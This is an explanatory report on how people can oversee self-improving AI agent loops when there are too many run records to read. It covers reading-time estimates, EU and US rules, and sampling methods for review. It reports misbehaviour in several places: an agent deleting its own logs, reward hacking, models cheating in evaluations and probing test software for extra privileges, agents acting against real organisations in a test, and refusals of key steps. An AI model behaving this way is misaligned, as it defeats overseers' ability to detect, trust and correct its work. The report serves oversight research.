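# Human oversight of self-improving AI agents when there are too many records to read

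## How a self-improving agent loop works and why nobody can read all of it

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands and edit files, read the results and choose its next step. The harness is the prompts, rules, tools and code around the model that make it an agent. A self-improving agent loop automates the work of improving an agent. In each round, the loop changes the agent, tests the changed version on many tasks, and keeps or rejects it. Later rounds build on the versions the loop kept.

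Every test produces a trajectory, the full record of one agent run's inputs, reasoning text, tool calls, results and final output. Engineers who improve an agent by hand learn a good deal from these records. A self-improving loop produces far more of them than its owners can read, but the owners are still responsible for the resulting agent. Anyone who runs a loop or has to vouch for one must therefore work out how to review the agent without reading every record.

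The idea of a self-improving program is older than language models. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a practical AI system, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with testing. Its system is still the easiest one to learn from, though the models it uses are now old.

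### One round of the loop

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent and builds up an archive of versions. A round opens with the choice of a parent, the version that the round will modify. The loop draws it at random from the archive, with this weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

The score is the share of test tasks that the agent solved. An agent with no children has a weight of 0.5 if its score is 0.5 and about 0.05 if its score is 0.2, so the loop picks the stronger agent about ten times as often. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight also falls to 0.05, and the search spreads to other branches.

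Next, a model or program called the proposer suggests a change. Here the proposer was OpenAI's o1, which received the parent's code, the log of a task the parent had failed, the parent's attempted fix, and the private tests for that task with their results. From these it wrote up one general improvement as a software ticket, and the parent then carried out the ticket on its own code. The changed version of the agent is called a candidate until it is accepted or rejected.

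The evaluator, a set of tasks plus the code that scores them, then measures the candidate. In the main experiment, the tasks came from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues in Python software projects. Testing costs money, so it ran in stages. Each candidate first attempted 10 tasks to check whether it could still edit code at all. Those that could then attempted 50 more. A candidate that solved over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked in the archive's top two attempted another 140.

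The last step is the acceptance gate, the automatic rule that decides whether a candidate replaces the current version. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead keeps old versions in an archive and adds any candidate that compiles and can still edit a codebase, even if it scores lower than its parent. The score then affects how likely the candidate is to be picked as the next parent. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) describes a similar initial gate in a successor system, Hyperagents, which doesn't require a candidate to reach a threshold based on its parent's score.

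Letting lower-scoring versions become parents was useful. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their own parents, and when Zhang and colleagues made the loop always pick the top scorer as parent, it reached 39.7% on SWE-bench, against 50.0% for the full design. But this also makes review harder, because a reviewer cannot dismiss the low scorers as dead ends.

The run lasted 80 rounds, with one new agent in each, took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The published algorithm has no approval gate, which is a point where the process stops until a named person decides. There was also no promotion, which is the move of an accepted version from the test environment into real use. The researchers kept every agent in a sandbox with time limits and restricted network access. These measures are safeguards, which are rules, checks or permission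 limits that are each meant to prevent a particular harm. A controlled prototype is a loop that runs in a restricted environment, with limited permissions and no direct effect on real users.

### What the loop may change

The Darwin Gödel Machine is allowed to rewrite the agent's own Python code, including its prompts, tools and workflow. For example, the agent did better after rewrites let it view a file by line ranges and replace a single string instead of overwriting the whole file. Other rewrites had it make several attempts at a task and use a model to choose the best. The system is not allowed to change the archive, the rule for picking parents, or the handwritten prompt that produces the tickets.

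*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed the last of those limits. A hyperagent is a single editable program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which writes the modifications, so the meta agent can rewrite itself. Its initial instruction is one line telling it to modify any part of the codebase. It can change prompts, output parsing, tools, memory, logging, error handling and the number of model calls. The evaluator, the task data, the underlying model, the number of rounds and (except in one side experiment) the choice of parents stay fixed.

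The freedom to edit the proposer had measurable effects. During runs on reviewing papers and designing rewards for a simulated robot, the meta agents built themselves a performance tracker and a persistent memory of what had worked. The researchers then froze these evolved meta agents and tested them on an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 rounds, they produced task agents with a median accuracy gain of 0.62 over the basic task agent they started from. The original meta agent, starting from the same task agent, had a median gain of zero. Part of any such gain comes from correcting the answer format, since the basic task agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. Still, whoever reviews a loop like this has to follow changes both in how the agent works and in how the loop arrives at its changes. The loop can also edit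 its logging, which review depends on, and in one Darwin Gödel Machine experiment an agent removed some logs.

Even with a fixed evaluator, a trustworthy score requires held-out tasks, which neither the proposer nor the acceptance gate has used. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 50.0% is not a held-out score, because the proposer saw private tests from the same benchmark. Zhang and colleagues inspected logs and code changes by hand and found no hard-coded answers. Their better evidence comes from Polyglot, a different coding benchmark, where the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% and the starting agent scored 14.2%. Hyperagents reserved separate test tasks for the final measurement from the outset.

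Neither system retrains its model. Retraining changes the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, and some other self-improving systems do update weights on data they have generated themselves. Those changes are harder to review. A harness change is text, so a person can read the altered lines and restore the old ones, but nobody can read altered weights that way. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, add that a flaw that reaches a trained model may escape detection and is costly to remove because the model must be trained again.

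Changing only the harness can still have large effects. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the fixed model, the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 19.0% of 200 tasks with its starting harness and 59.5% with its evolved harness. Harness changes also don't always happen in separate rounds. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) includes Live-SWE-Agent, which edits its own tools while it works on a task, so a change and its first use can occur in a single trajectory.

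### How long the reading would take

Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that a loop makes 80 candidates and tests each on 200 tasks, producing 16,000 trajectories. If each trajectory is 50,000 tokens long (tokens are the fragments of text that a language model processes), it contains about 37,500 words, at three quarters of a word per token. Someone reading 240 words a minute would need about 2.6 hours to read one trajectory and about 41,700 hours to read them all, or about 21 years at 2,000 working hours a year.

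The Darwin Gödel Machine produced less to read than this illustration because it tested candidates in stages. About half of its candidates could still edit code, which suggests roughly 2,850 test runs before the 140-task extensions. At the same assumed length, these would take 7,400 hours to read. The run lasted two weeks, so keeping pace with it would have taken more than 90 full-time readers. The illustration would take about 520 over the same period.

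*The View from Nowhere* (2026) compares the measured token use of two methods for evolving coding agents, its own PCE and a rival called GEA, over 20 generations each. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) estimates average token use for Hyperagents over 40 generations, both on coding alone and on a joint run across domains. The table converts these totals into reading time at the same assumed reading speed.

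| Run | Tokens (millions) | Hours to read | Working years | Origin of the token count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 800 | 41,700 | 21 | Assumed |
| GEA | 2,786 | 145,100 | 73 | *The View from Nowhere* |
| PCE | 698 | 36,400 | 18 | *The View from Nowhere* |
| Hyperagents, joint | 102 | 5,300 | 2.6 | *Predict Before You Modify* |
| Hyperagents, coding | 49 | 2,600 | 1.3 | *Predict Before You Modify* |

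These hours are too high for a reader who skips repetition. The GEA and PCE totals include cached input, which is text the model has already processed and receives again in a later call, so the amount of distinct text is smaller, perhaps much smaller. But 240 words a minute is a pace for ordinary prose, and trajectories are full of code and error messages, which take longer to read.

The lower rows also show that "nobody can read all of it" is as much about the labor required as about whether it is possible. A dozen people could read one Hyperagents coding run in five or six weeks. But Zhang and colleagues, who state that they maintained human oversight throughout, ran each Hyperagents experiment five times, so the readers would still have four runs left.

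About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to figures the company published in September 2026 and reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The calculations above don't apply to these agents, because they do many kinds of work and are not rounds of a single loop. Agents made more than a billion decisions in August, according to the same figures. A person who spent one second on each decision would need about 139 working years to review them all.

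### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives a useful definition of oversight that doesn't require reading everything. Under this definition, people have oversight of an AI research and development process to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it, so that it produces the outputs they want. Reviewing outputs for errors is one way to exercise control. Understanding and control are both necessary, so a person lacks oversight if they understand a loop but cannot stop it, or if they can stop it but don't know when they should.

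Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, including expertise, working hours and tools. The oversight gap is the difference between demand and the oversight the process actually gets. It is calculated from the oversight provided rather than from capacity, because an organisation can leave capacity unused, to save money or through neglect. In the illustration, two reviewers working full time through a two-week run could read about 61 of the 16,000 trajectories. If their manager gives them other work, they read none, and the gap grows although capacity has not changed.

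Chan and colleagues think automation could either widen or narrow the gap. It could narrow it because agents that write code and run experiments free researchers to spend time on oversight. Agents also leave logs and reasoning text that make their work easier to audit than a person's, and researchers can watch agents constantly, which people would not accept for themselves. Automated research could also produce better monitors, which are AI models or programs that read trajectories and flag some for people. More capable systems may also make fewer mistakes, which would lower the demand for oversight.

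Automated researchers work faster than people and produce more code, experiments and decisions to review. They may also make more errors, whether through inability, tampering by an adversary, or reward hacking, where a system games its score instead of doing the task. Faster progress raises the stakes of each decision. Meanwhile, the human capacity to review this work may shrink, because companies could employ fewer researchers, and those who remain could lose the detailed knowledge of the code they need to spot errors.

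Several of the hopeful arguments depend on what organisations choose to do. Freed time improves oversight only if someone spends it on oversight, and Chan and colleagues concede that researchers might use it to advance capabilities, which would increase the demand for oversight. Detailed logs help the people who open them, but reading them all would take 21 years. The argument about volume does not depend on such choices, because a loop that runs more tests makes more records. The net effect remains uncertain, and Chan and colleagues propose metrics for tracking it because the data are lacking.

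### Too much to read, or too hard to understand

Oversight can fail because there are too many records to read, or because the records are too hard to understand. Most of the steps in a Darwin Gödel Machine trajectory are shell commands and edits to Python files, which a competent programmer can follow, but there are thousands of trajectories. A proof that uses unfamiliar mathematics might be only two pages long and still be too hard for any of its readers to understand. Hiring more readers, sampling and filtering all help with volume but not with difficulty.

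Research on scalable oversight has dealt mainly with the second problem. One common definition of the term is supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Bodkin and colleagues argue that volume will threaten human oversight long before experts become unable to understand AI output, and they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to volumes like these. That order looks right for loops that change the harness, because they still produce ordinary code. Bodkin and colleagues also report that human review is declining in open-source AI projects, where people can in principle read the code.

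Over a long enough run, the two problems combine. A late candidate carries the edits of all its ancestors, and Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could make an agent's internal logic steadily more complex and harder to interpret. A reviewer with plenty of time to read the newest candidate's trajectories might still not be able to tell why it works, because the reasons lie in changes made forty rounds earlier that nobody read.

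## What laws and official guidance require of human oversight

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets duties according to the risk a system poses, contains some of the most detailed legal rules on human oversight of AI. Article 14 covers oversight itself, and other articles cover logs, overseers, and changes to a system after its release. These articles require that people can notice when something goes wrong, which is difficult when most records go unread, but they don't require anyone to read every record.

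### Which agents the EU rules cover

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and law enforcement, and systems in products already regulated by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Agents have no separate category. The European Commission says in its FAQ that the ordinary rules for AI systems apply to them, though it calls its thinking on agents preliminary. The FAQ also includes an estimate, made when the Act was still a proposal, that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. Article 14 therefore probably covers a loop that improves an agent for ranking job applicants, but probably not one that improves a general bug-fixing agent.

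Article 2 of the AI Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It also exempts research, testing or development before a system goes on the market or into service, although other EU law still applies to that work. This pre-market exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

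A controlled prototype will usually count as exempt pre-market work because it has no direct effect on real users. Promotion ends that exemption, even if the company never sells the agent, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. For example, a company puts a self-improving hiring agent into service when it uses the agent only on its own applicants. If the improvement loop scores candidate versions of the agent on live applications, the exemption has probably ended before promotion, since this looks like real-world testing.

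The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amends the Act. Under the amended *Article 113*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU delayed the rules because standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

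Systems already on the market by the relevant date get a grace period as long as their design stays the same. A recital (an explanatory paragraph with no binding force of its own) adds that the full duties apply after any significant design change made after that date. A loop that keeps rewriting a deployed agent could therefore end the grace period quickly, although the recital doesn't specify how large a change must be to count as significant. The Commission may also limit duties under Articles 9 to 15, including the oversight duties, for some Annex I products where product law already protects people at least as well. It must specify those limits by 2 August 2027.

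### Article 14 clause by clause

Under the EU AI Act, the provider is the organisation that puts a system on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. One company can be both. *Article 14*, as worded on the European Commission's page, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build some measures into the system and identify others for the deployer to carry out. Paragraph 4 lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

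The trajectories that a loop produces while testing candidates are development records, and Article 14 does not require anyone to read them. But much of what anyone knows about the agent's limits comes from those tests. Once in use, the agent produces new trajectories, possibly just as many.

Clause (a) requires that overseers can properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, which they can do without reading every trajectory. An overseer would probably learn more from results on held-out tasks, broken down by type of task, and a close look at some failures than from months of reading. But the provider has to update the results and the review of failures whenever the loop promotes a new version, because the new version may fail in different places. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the article does not specify well how much understanding is enough.

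The same clause requires that overseers can "duly monitor" the system and detect anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance. This is the hardest part of Article 14 to meet without reading every trajectory. A general rise in errors will appear in summary statistics, but a single run in which the agent copied a confidential file may leave no trace outside its own trajectory. Someone who reads a random 1% of trajectories has a 99% chance of missing that one. Software can search the rest, but it will miss some faults too. The words "duly" and "proportionate" leave room for partial reading, and the article sets no minimum detection rate.

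Clause (b) requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A provider can address this through training and interface design, however many trajectories there are. The clause is fairly weak because a person can be aware of the tendency and still give in to it.

Under clause (c), overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly. An overseer of a hiring agent, for example, might need to know whether a score of 80 is a probability, a rank or an invented number. Documentation can cover this for all outputs at once. But if an applicant disputes a particular ranking, somebody may have to read the agent's trajectory for that applicant, so the deployer has to be able to find it.

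Clause (d) also requires that overseers be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They can have this power without reading any records, but using it depends on the monitoring in clause (a), because people cannot override a decision they have not noticed. Reversal is harder with agents than with systems that only make recommendations, because an agent may already have acted, for example by sending a rejection email. The harness therefore has to hold back actions that nobody can undo. The loop's own changes are easier to reverse, provided the owner keeps working versions of earlier agents.

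A person can use the stop button in clause (e) without reading any records. It must bring the system to a halt in a safe state, so an engineer has to decide what happens to a half-finished database update when someone presses it. In a self-improving loop, the stop control should also be outside the code that the loop can edit.

Paragraph 5 of Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd by their face. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can lift this requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate. Article 14 explicitly requires a human check of each output only for this kind of system. That is a good reason to think it does not generally require one, although checking each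 decision could still be a proportionate measure for a very risky agent.

### Logs, competent people and feedback loops

Unread records are still useful if someone can search them after an incident. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring by the deployer and, after release, by the provider. Saving complete trajectories would be one way to do this, but the article does not require it for every system. The owner of a high-risk agent would be wise to prevent the self-improvement loop from changing the logging code.

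A log of what an agent did may not show what its overseers did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI do together. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. The paper's argument goes further than the wording of Article 12, but a deployer that wants to prove a person considered an alert needs a record of who saw it and what they decided.

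Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions for use. If it has reason to think that following those instructions may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The deployer is free to organise its own staff, so it may divide the reading of records between people and software, but an overseer without authority to suspend the agent would not satisfy the article.

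The competence duty in Article 26 is stronger than the general AI literacy duty in Article 4. The Omnibus rewrote Article 4 so that organisations must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. It did not amend Article 26.

Article 15(4), reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds a duty for providers of systems that continue to learn after release. They must develop these systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a loop might improve a hiring agent by using the careers of people the company hired. Because the agent helped choose those people, the loop has no data on how the rejected applicants would have done, and a bias against some of them can persist or grow. A reader could not detect this bias from any single trajectory. Detecting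 it requires a comparison across groups of applicants, or a test set that the agent's choices did not shape.

The European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes learning as automatically adapting how functions are carried out. An agent that rewrites its prompts and tools while in use appears to fit that description, even if its model's weights stay fixed.

### Authorising changes in advance

A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, in which the provider demonstrates that the system meets the Act's requirements. It needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which the definition reproduced by Osborne Clarke describes as a change after release that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A loop that promotes a new version every week could in principle trigger a new assessment each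 time.

Under Article 43(4), as set out on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial modifications, and so need no new assessment, if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The Omnibus replaced paragraph 3 of the article but did not change paragraph 4. The recital on learning adds that the provider must have assessed the changes at that point. It gives a change of software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance and so require a new assessment.

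A provider could plausibly describe a loop that only rewords one prompt, within fixed limits and against fixed tests. It would struggle to describe Hyperagents, because that system's initial instruction allows changes to any part of the codebase. For most Annex III uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment without an external body, so it may be the only judge of its own list of permitted changes until an authority investigates.

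The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed version of this idea for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to market the device, and the FDA reviews them together. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application, but changes outside it may need one. The legal basis is section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA's guidance on what to put in a plan is advisory, but the authorised plan limits what the manufacturer may change without going back to the agency.

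A plan has three parts, which are easiest to see with an invented example. Take an agent that sorts chest X-rays by urgency, together with a loop that improves its harness:

- The description of modifications lists what may change. The loop may reword the agent's instructions and change the order of its checks, but it may not add tools or accept other kinds of scan.
- The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. A new version must miss no more urgent cases than the current one on a fixed set of held-out X-rays, and the manufacturer must be able to restore the old version.
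- The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how the protocol controls those risks, and what the changes might do in combination.

Under this arrangement, the FDA's reviewers examine one plan and the manufacturer's staff examine a test report for each new version, while most trajectories stay unread. The impact assessment's coverage of combined effects matters especially for a self-improvement loop, because fifty small edits that each pass can add up to an agent that nobody described in the plan. If the held-out X-rays include too few rare conditions, the tests won't reliably separate bad versions from good ones, and the plan will authorise both.

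The FDA's scheme covers only medical devices. Other organisations can copy its structure by writing the plan first and then restricting the loop's permissions to match, but this gives them no legal authorisation.

### The Spanish guideline and the unfinished standard

In practical guidance that is not legally binding, Spain's AI supervision agency recommends stricter human checks than the wording of Article 14 requires (AESIA, 2025). The agency distinguishes a human in the loop, who intervenes in every action before it takes effect, from a human on the loop, who reviews automated actions afterwards and can reverse them. For high-risk uses, it usually recommends a human in the loop, even when the volume is high. It does not particularly recommend reviewing actions afterwards, because harm to people's rights may be hard to reverse.

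The guideline's examples suggest that this advice covers each decision that affects somebody, rather than every step an agent takes. In one, a doctor validates each insulin dose that a system proposes, and in the other, an official validates the amount of aid for each family. Neither reads the steps that led to the decision. Taken literally, the advice would rule out most agents in high-risk uses, since one task can involve hundreds of tool calls and, as the guideline notes, a person often cannot intervene in every action because there are too many. Under the narrower reading, a recruiter would approve every rejection from a hiring agent without reading every file the agent opened. That is possible for a few hundred applicants, but a recruiter with thousands would have little time for each.

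AESIA also suggests a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces wrong outputs in a test environment to check whether overseers notice them. A deployer could include an absurd ranking among fifty ordinary ones and count how many reviewers approve it. This method works however many trajectories the agent produces. The guideline limits it to test environments because an error planted during real use could lead to an actual mistake.

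It also recommends training with an evaluation at the end. In the insulin example, it calls for special attention whenever there is a new version of the system. A loop that promotes a new agent every day would leave no time for that. Releasing accepted changes in batches, perhaps once a month, would give overseers time to learn about the system they oversee.

The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. It was still under development when AESIA revised its guideline in December 2025. The finished standard should provide more detail and could settle much that Article 14 leaves open. Providers that follow an official harmonised standard can presume that they meet the legal requirements it covers, but following a draft gives them no such presumption.

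### Evidence for each action or for the system

Without a finished standard, people disagree about what a deployer must be able to show. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a forum that the Commission hosts, argues that oversight of agents needs evidence for each action. It is one contributor's opinion, not the Commission's, and it promotes an open-source tool for producing such evidence. The post's main example is an agent with permission to read, export and delete data. Each of the agent's calls looks harmless on its own, but together they can amount to theft, and tests of the model before release might miss it.

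The post therefore recommends that software permit each consequential action, deny it or refer it to a person, and record the reason. Each risk score should come with a measure of its uncertainty, since a score of 0.4 warrants more caution if the true value could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.85 than if it is between 0.35 and 0.45. The records should be tamper-evident, and the scoring should adapt as the agent's tools and users change.

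Remy Wehrung, in replies from April and May 2026, objects that this is the wrong place to look for responsibility. He thinks the more basic question is why the developer gave the agent those three permissions together. He also worries that a supervisory tool nobody can inspect just adds another opaque system, and he compares constant checking to reviewing every keystroke of every bank employee. Henri Sirkkavaara, who defends the post, answers that banks do score every transaction automatically and send only a small fraction to people. He argues that without records of what the agent did, outsiders have only the deployer's word that its permissions were safe. Wehrung later accepts that records and design depend on each other.

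The Act partly supports each of them. Article 14 requires measures that match an agent's autonomy, which favours more detailed records for agents that act without asking. But it does not expressly require a decision and a reason for every action, so the post presents a sensible design as if it were a legal duty. The post's own example also shows a limit of checking actions one at a time. The theft appears only in the sequence, so the checker, whether human or software, has to look at the whole trajectory. Wehrung's remedy handles this case with less effort, since an agent that cannot export data cannot steal it that way. For permissions that an agent does need, records of its actions remain necessary, and a person can read the few that the software refers to them.

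### Guidance and state law in the United States

American banks have long followed official guidance on model risk, the danger of loss from models that are wrong or misused. According to Bodkin and colleagues, the 2026 revision states that generative and agentic AI are new and fast-changing and so "not within the scope of this guidance". A bank therefore cannot cite it as an official standard for overseeing a self-improving agent, though the bank's other legal obligations still apply.

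The AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, is broader but voluntary. *When AI Runs Itself* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Katten, notes that the framework calls for defined oversight roles and treats the ability to shut a system down as a practical safety measure. The firm proposes going further, with documented human approval before a model modifies itself and a named senior person who answers for its conduct. A reviewer could manage to approve each candidate in a loop like the Darwin Gödel Machine, which ran 80 rounds in two weeks. That is about six decisions a day, though the reviewer would still see only a summary of most of the evidence.

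State law covers some work inside AI companies that the EU Act exempts as research. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework, which must cover how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks, every three months by default. The framework must explain how the developer uses third parties to assess risks, but the law does not require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. A company that only changes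 the harness around a model it buys would not normally count as a frontier developer under the California law, however many trajectories its loop produces.

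## Choosing which trajectories people read

An organisation that cannot read every trajectory must choose which ones to read, and how it chooses limits what it can claim afterwards. Reading a random sample supports claims about the whole pool, such as "fewer than 1% of trajectories contain this fault". Directed reading, which picks the trajectories that are most likely to be bad or would matter most if they were, finds more problems per hour but doesn't by itself support claims about the rest.

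### What a random sample can find

Let p be the share of trajectories that are bad, meaning that they contain the fault the reader is looking for. One trajectory picked at random is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent picks are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one bad trajectory is therefore:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a loop has produced 100,000 trajectories and 10 of them are bad, p is 0.0001. A reader who picks 300 at random then has about a 3% chance (1 − 0.9999^300) of finding a bad one. Reading those 300 would take one person nearly five months at 2.6 hours each, the reading time in the earlier illustration.

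The reader doesn't know that there are ten bad trajectories, and 300 clean readings only let them estimate an upper bound on the rate. The usual bound is the rate p at which n random readings would all be clean just 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so p ≈ 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and it gives the 95% upper bound when all n readings are clean. For 300 readings the bound is 1%, which would allow 1,000 bad trajectories, a hundred times the real number.

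To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten bad trajectories, the reader must read about 26,000 trajectories, or 34 working years' worth. This calculation differs slightly from the formula above because the reader never reads the same trajectory twice. A reader who covers a fraction f of the pool misses each bad trajectory with probability 1 − f and misses all ten with probability of about (1 − f)^10, which is 5% when f is 0.259.

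| Bad trajectories in 100,000 | Chance that 300 random readings include one | Readings for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1,000 | 95% | about 300 |
| 100 | 26% | about 2,950 |
| 10 | 3% | about 25,900 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 95,000 |

Random reading is therefore good at finding common faults. In cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. At that rate, 20 randomly chosen runs have a 95% chance of including a case. Successful cheating can be much rarer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US agency NIST, found that models solved the task by cheating in at least 0.3% of its logs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and at least 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. At exactly those rates, 300 randomly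 chosen logs would have a 59% chance of including a case on Cybench and a 26% chance on SWE-bench Verified. Because sampling works best against failures that recur, Bodkin and colleagues also propose it for checking whether staff understand their own work.

Random sampling is a poor defence against a rare, grave event. For that, an organisation needs permission limits, and alarms that go off whether or not anyone reads the record. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber test in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute's security team noticed on 28 July because of unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. In the technical paper, which the programmer Willison (2026) quotes, AISI counts 19 instances across 122 evaluation attempts and adds that the agents' attempts failed. A modest random sample would probably have included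 at least one of those instances. But the activity had begun on 25 July, and reading the trajectories after the test would have been too late to stop it.

All these figures are also correct only if the reader recognises every bad trajectory they read. If the reader catches only 80% of them, the bound after reading n trajectories and finding none bad rises to 3/(0.8n), which is 1.25% when n is 300.

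### Runs that share a cause

Trajectories from one loop resemble each other because the runs share prompts, code and stored information. Runs with the same prompt follow any misleading instruction in it. Versions with the same parent inherit its code, so if the parent skips tests it cannot pass, its descendants probably do too. Runs that can write to a common file or message board can copy each other's shortcuts. The meta agents in Hyperagents built themselves a persistent memory that allows the same kind of copying, because a trick stored in one round is available in all later rounds.

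The bound still holds for a finished pool if the reader draws single trajectories from it at random, because the random draw makes the samples independent. It can fail when reviewers read in batches or apply it to runs that haven't happened yet.

If the 300 readings consist of ten from each of 30 versions, and every version is either bad throughout or clean throughout, nine of the ten readings from each version add nothing. The reader has effectively made 30 observations, and the bound is 3/30, or 10%, instead of 1%. Real cases fall between these two bounds. A common approximation divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of readings per version and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same version, from 0 for unrelated runs to 1 for identical ones. With a ρ of 0.2, the 300 readings count as about 107 independent ones, and the bound is 2.8%. If every reading is clean, the reader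 can't estimate ρ from them, so the cautious choice is to count each version as one observation.

A clean sample from the first 40 rounds puts no bound on the rate of faults in round 41, because the new version may have a fault that no earlier version had. Its descendants then inherit the fault, which can spread from no runs to a large share of them within a few rounds. Anyone deciding whether to promote a version therefore needs a fresh sample of its runs. If those runs all use one shared channel, even a large sample may amount to a single observation of what happens after a bad idea appears there.

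### Directed reading

Suppose that 2,000 of the 100,000 trajectories include a step that touched permissions or the scoring code, and that all ten bad trajectories are among them. A reviewer who reads 300 of these 2,000 at random has about an 80% chance of seeing at least one bad trajectory, compared with 3% if the 300 are drawn from all 100,000.

A simple program can find these runs by searching for commands that change access rights or open the evaluator's files. They are worth reading because agents do attack their tests. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models probed the evaluation software for answers and tried to gain extra privileges on systems that were not their targets, sometimes including the one they were running on. Some loops can edit their own logs, so a gap in the logs is also a reason to read what remains.

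Dividing the pool into strata, or groups, by task and version and sampling from each one ensures that no task or version is left out. With 50 tasks, a random sample of a hundred trajectories will miss about seven tasks entirely on average, whereas taking two per task misses none. Covering every version matters as much. On Cybench, NIST identified three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a challenge with an answer from the internet and one in which o3 had, but none among nine other models. Someone who had read only those nine models' trajectories could truthfully have reported finding no such cheating.

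A sudden jump in score is another reason to read a candidate's trajectories, but not a reason to reject the candidate, since a better tool can produce a real jump. *Do Coding Agents Deceive Us?* proposes making jumps easier to interpret by using coding tests with a random element that keeps an honest agent's best achievable score below a known ceiling. If the ceiling were 80% on 200 independent tests, the best honest agent's score would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points. A candidate that scored 95% would be more than five standard deviations above the ceiling, and someone should find out how it got that score.

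Disagreement between scorers is useful when no ceiling exists. If the unit tests pass a solution and a second scorer rejects it, one of them is wrong, and the trajectory often contains the reason. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, suggest other places to look:

- successes with suspiciously few steps, which may have used a shortcut
- agents that solved hard tasks and failed easy ones
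- tasks where repeated attempts gave very different scores
- runs that barely passed or barely failed
- runs that ended near a limit on steps or tokens, or with tool errors

They also advise readers to cover more runs by reading only the beginning and end of some of them, or about five turns on either side of a suspicious moment.

Keyword search takes even less effort, but it misses a lot. Dubois and colleagues read some of the failures in one cybersecurity evaluation to find out why scores were so low, and found agents that had refused to carry out key steps. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found only a few of these refusals, because the models had phrased them in many ways.

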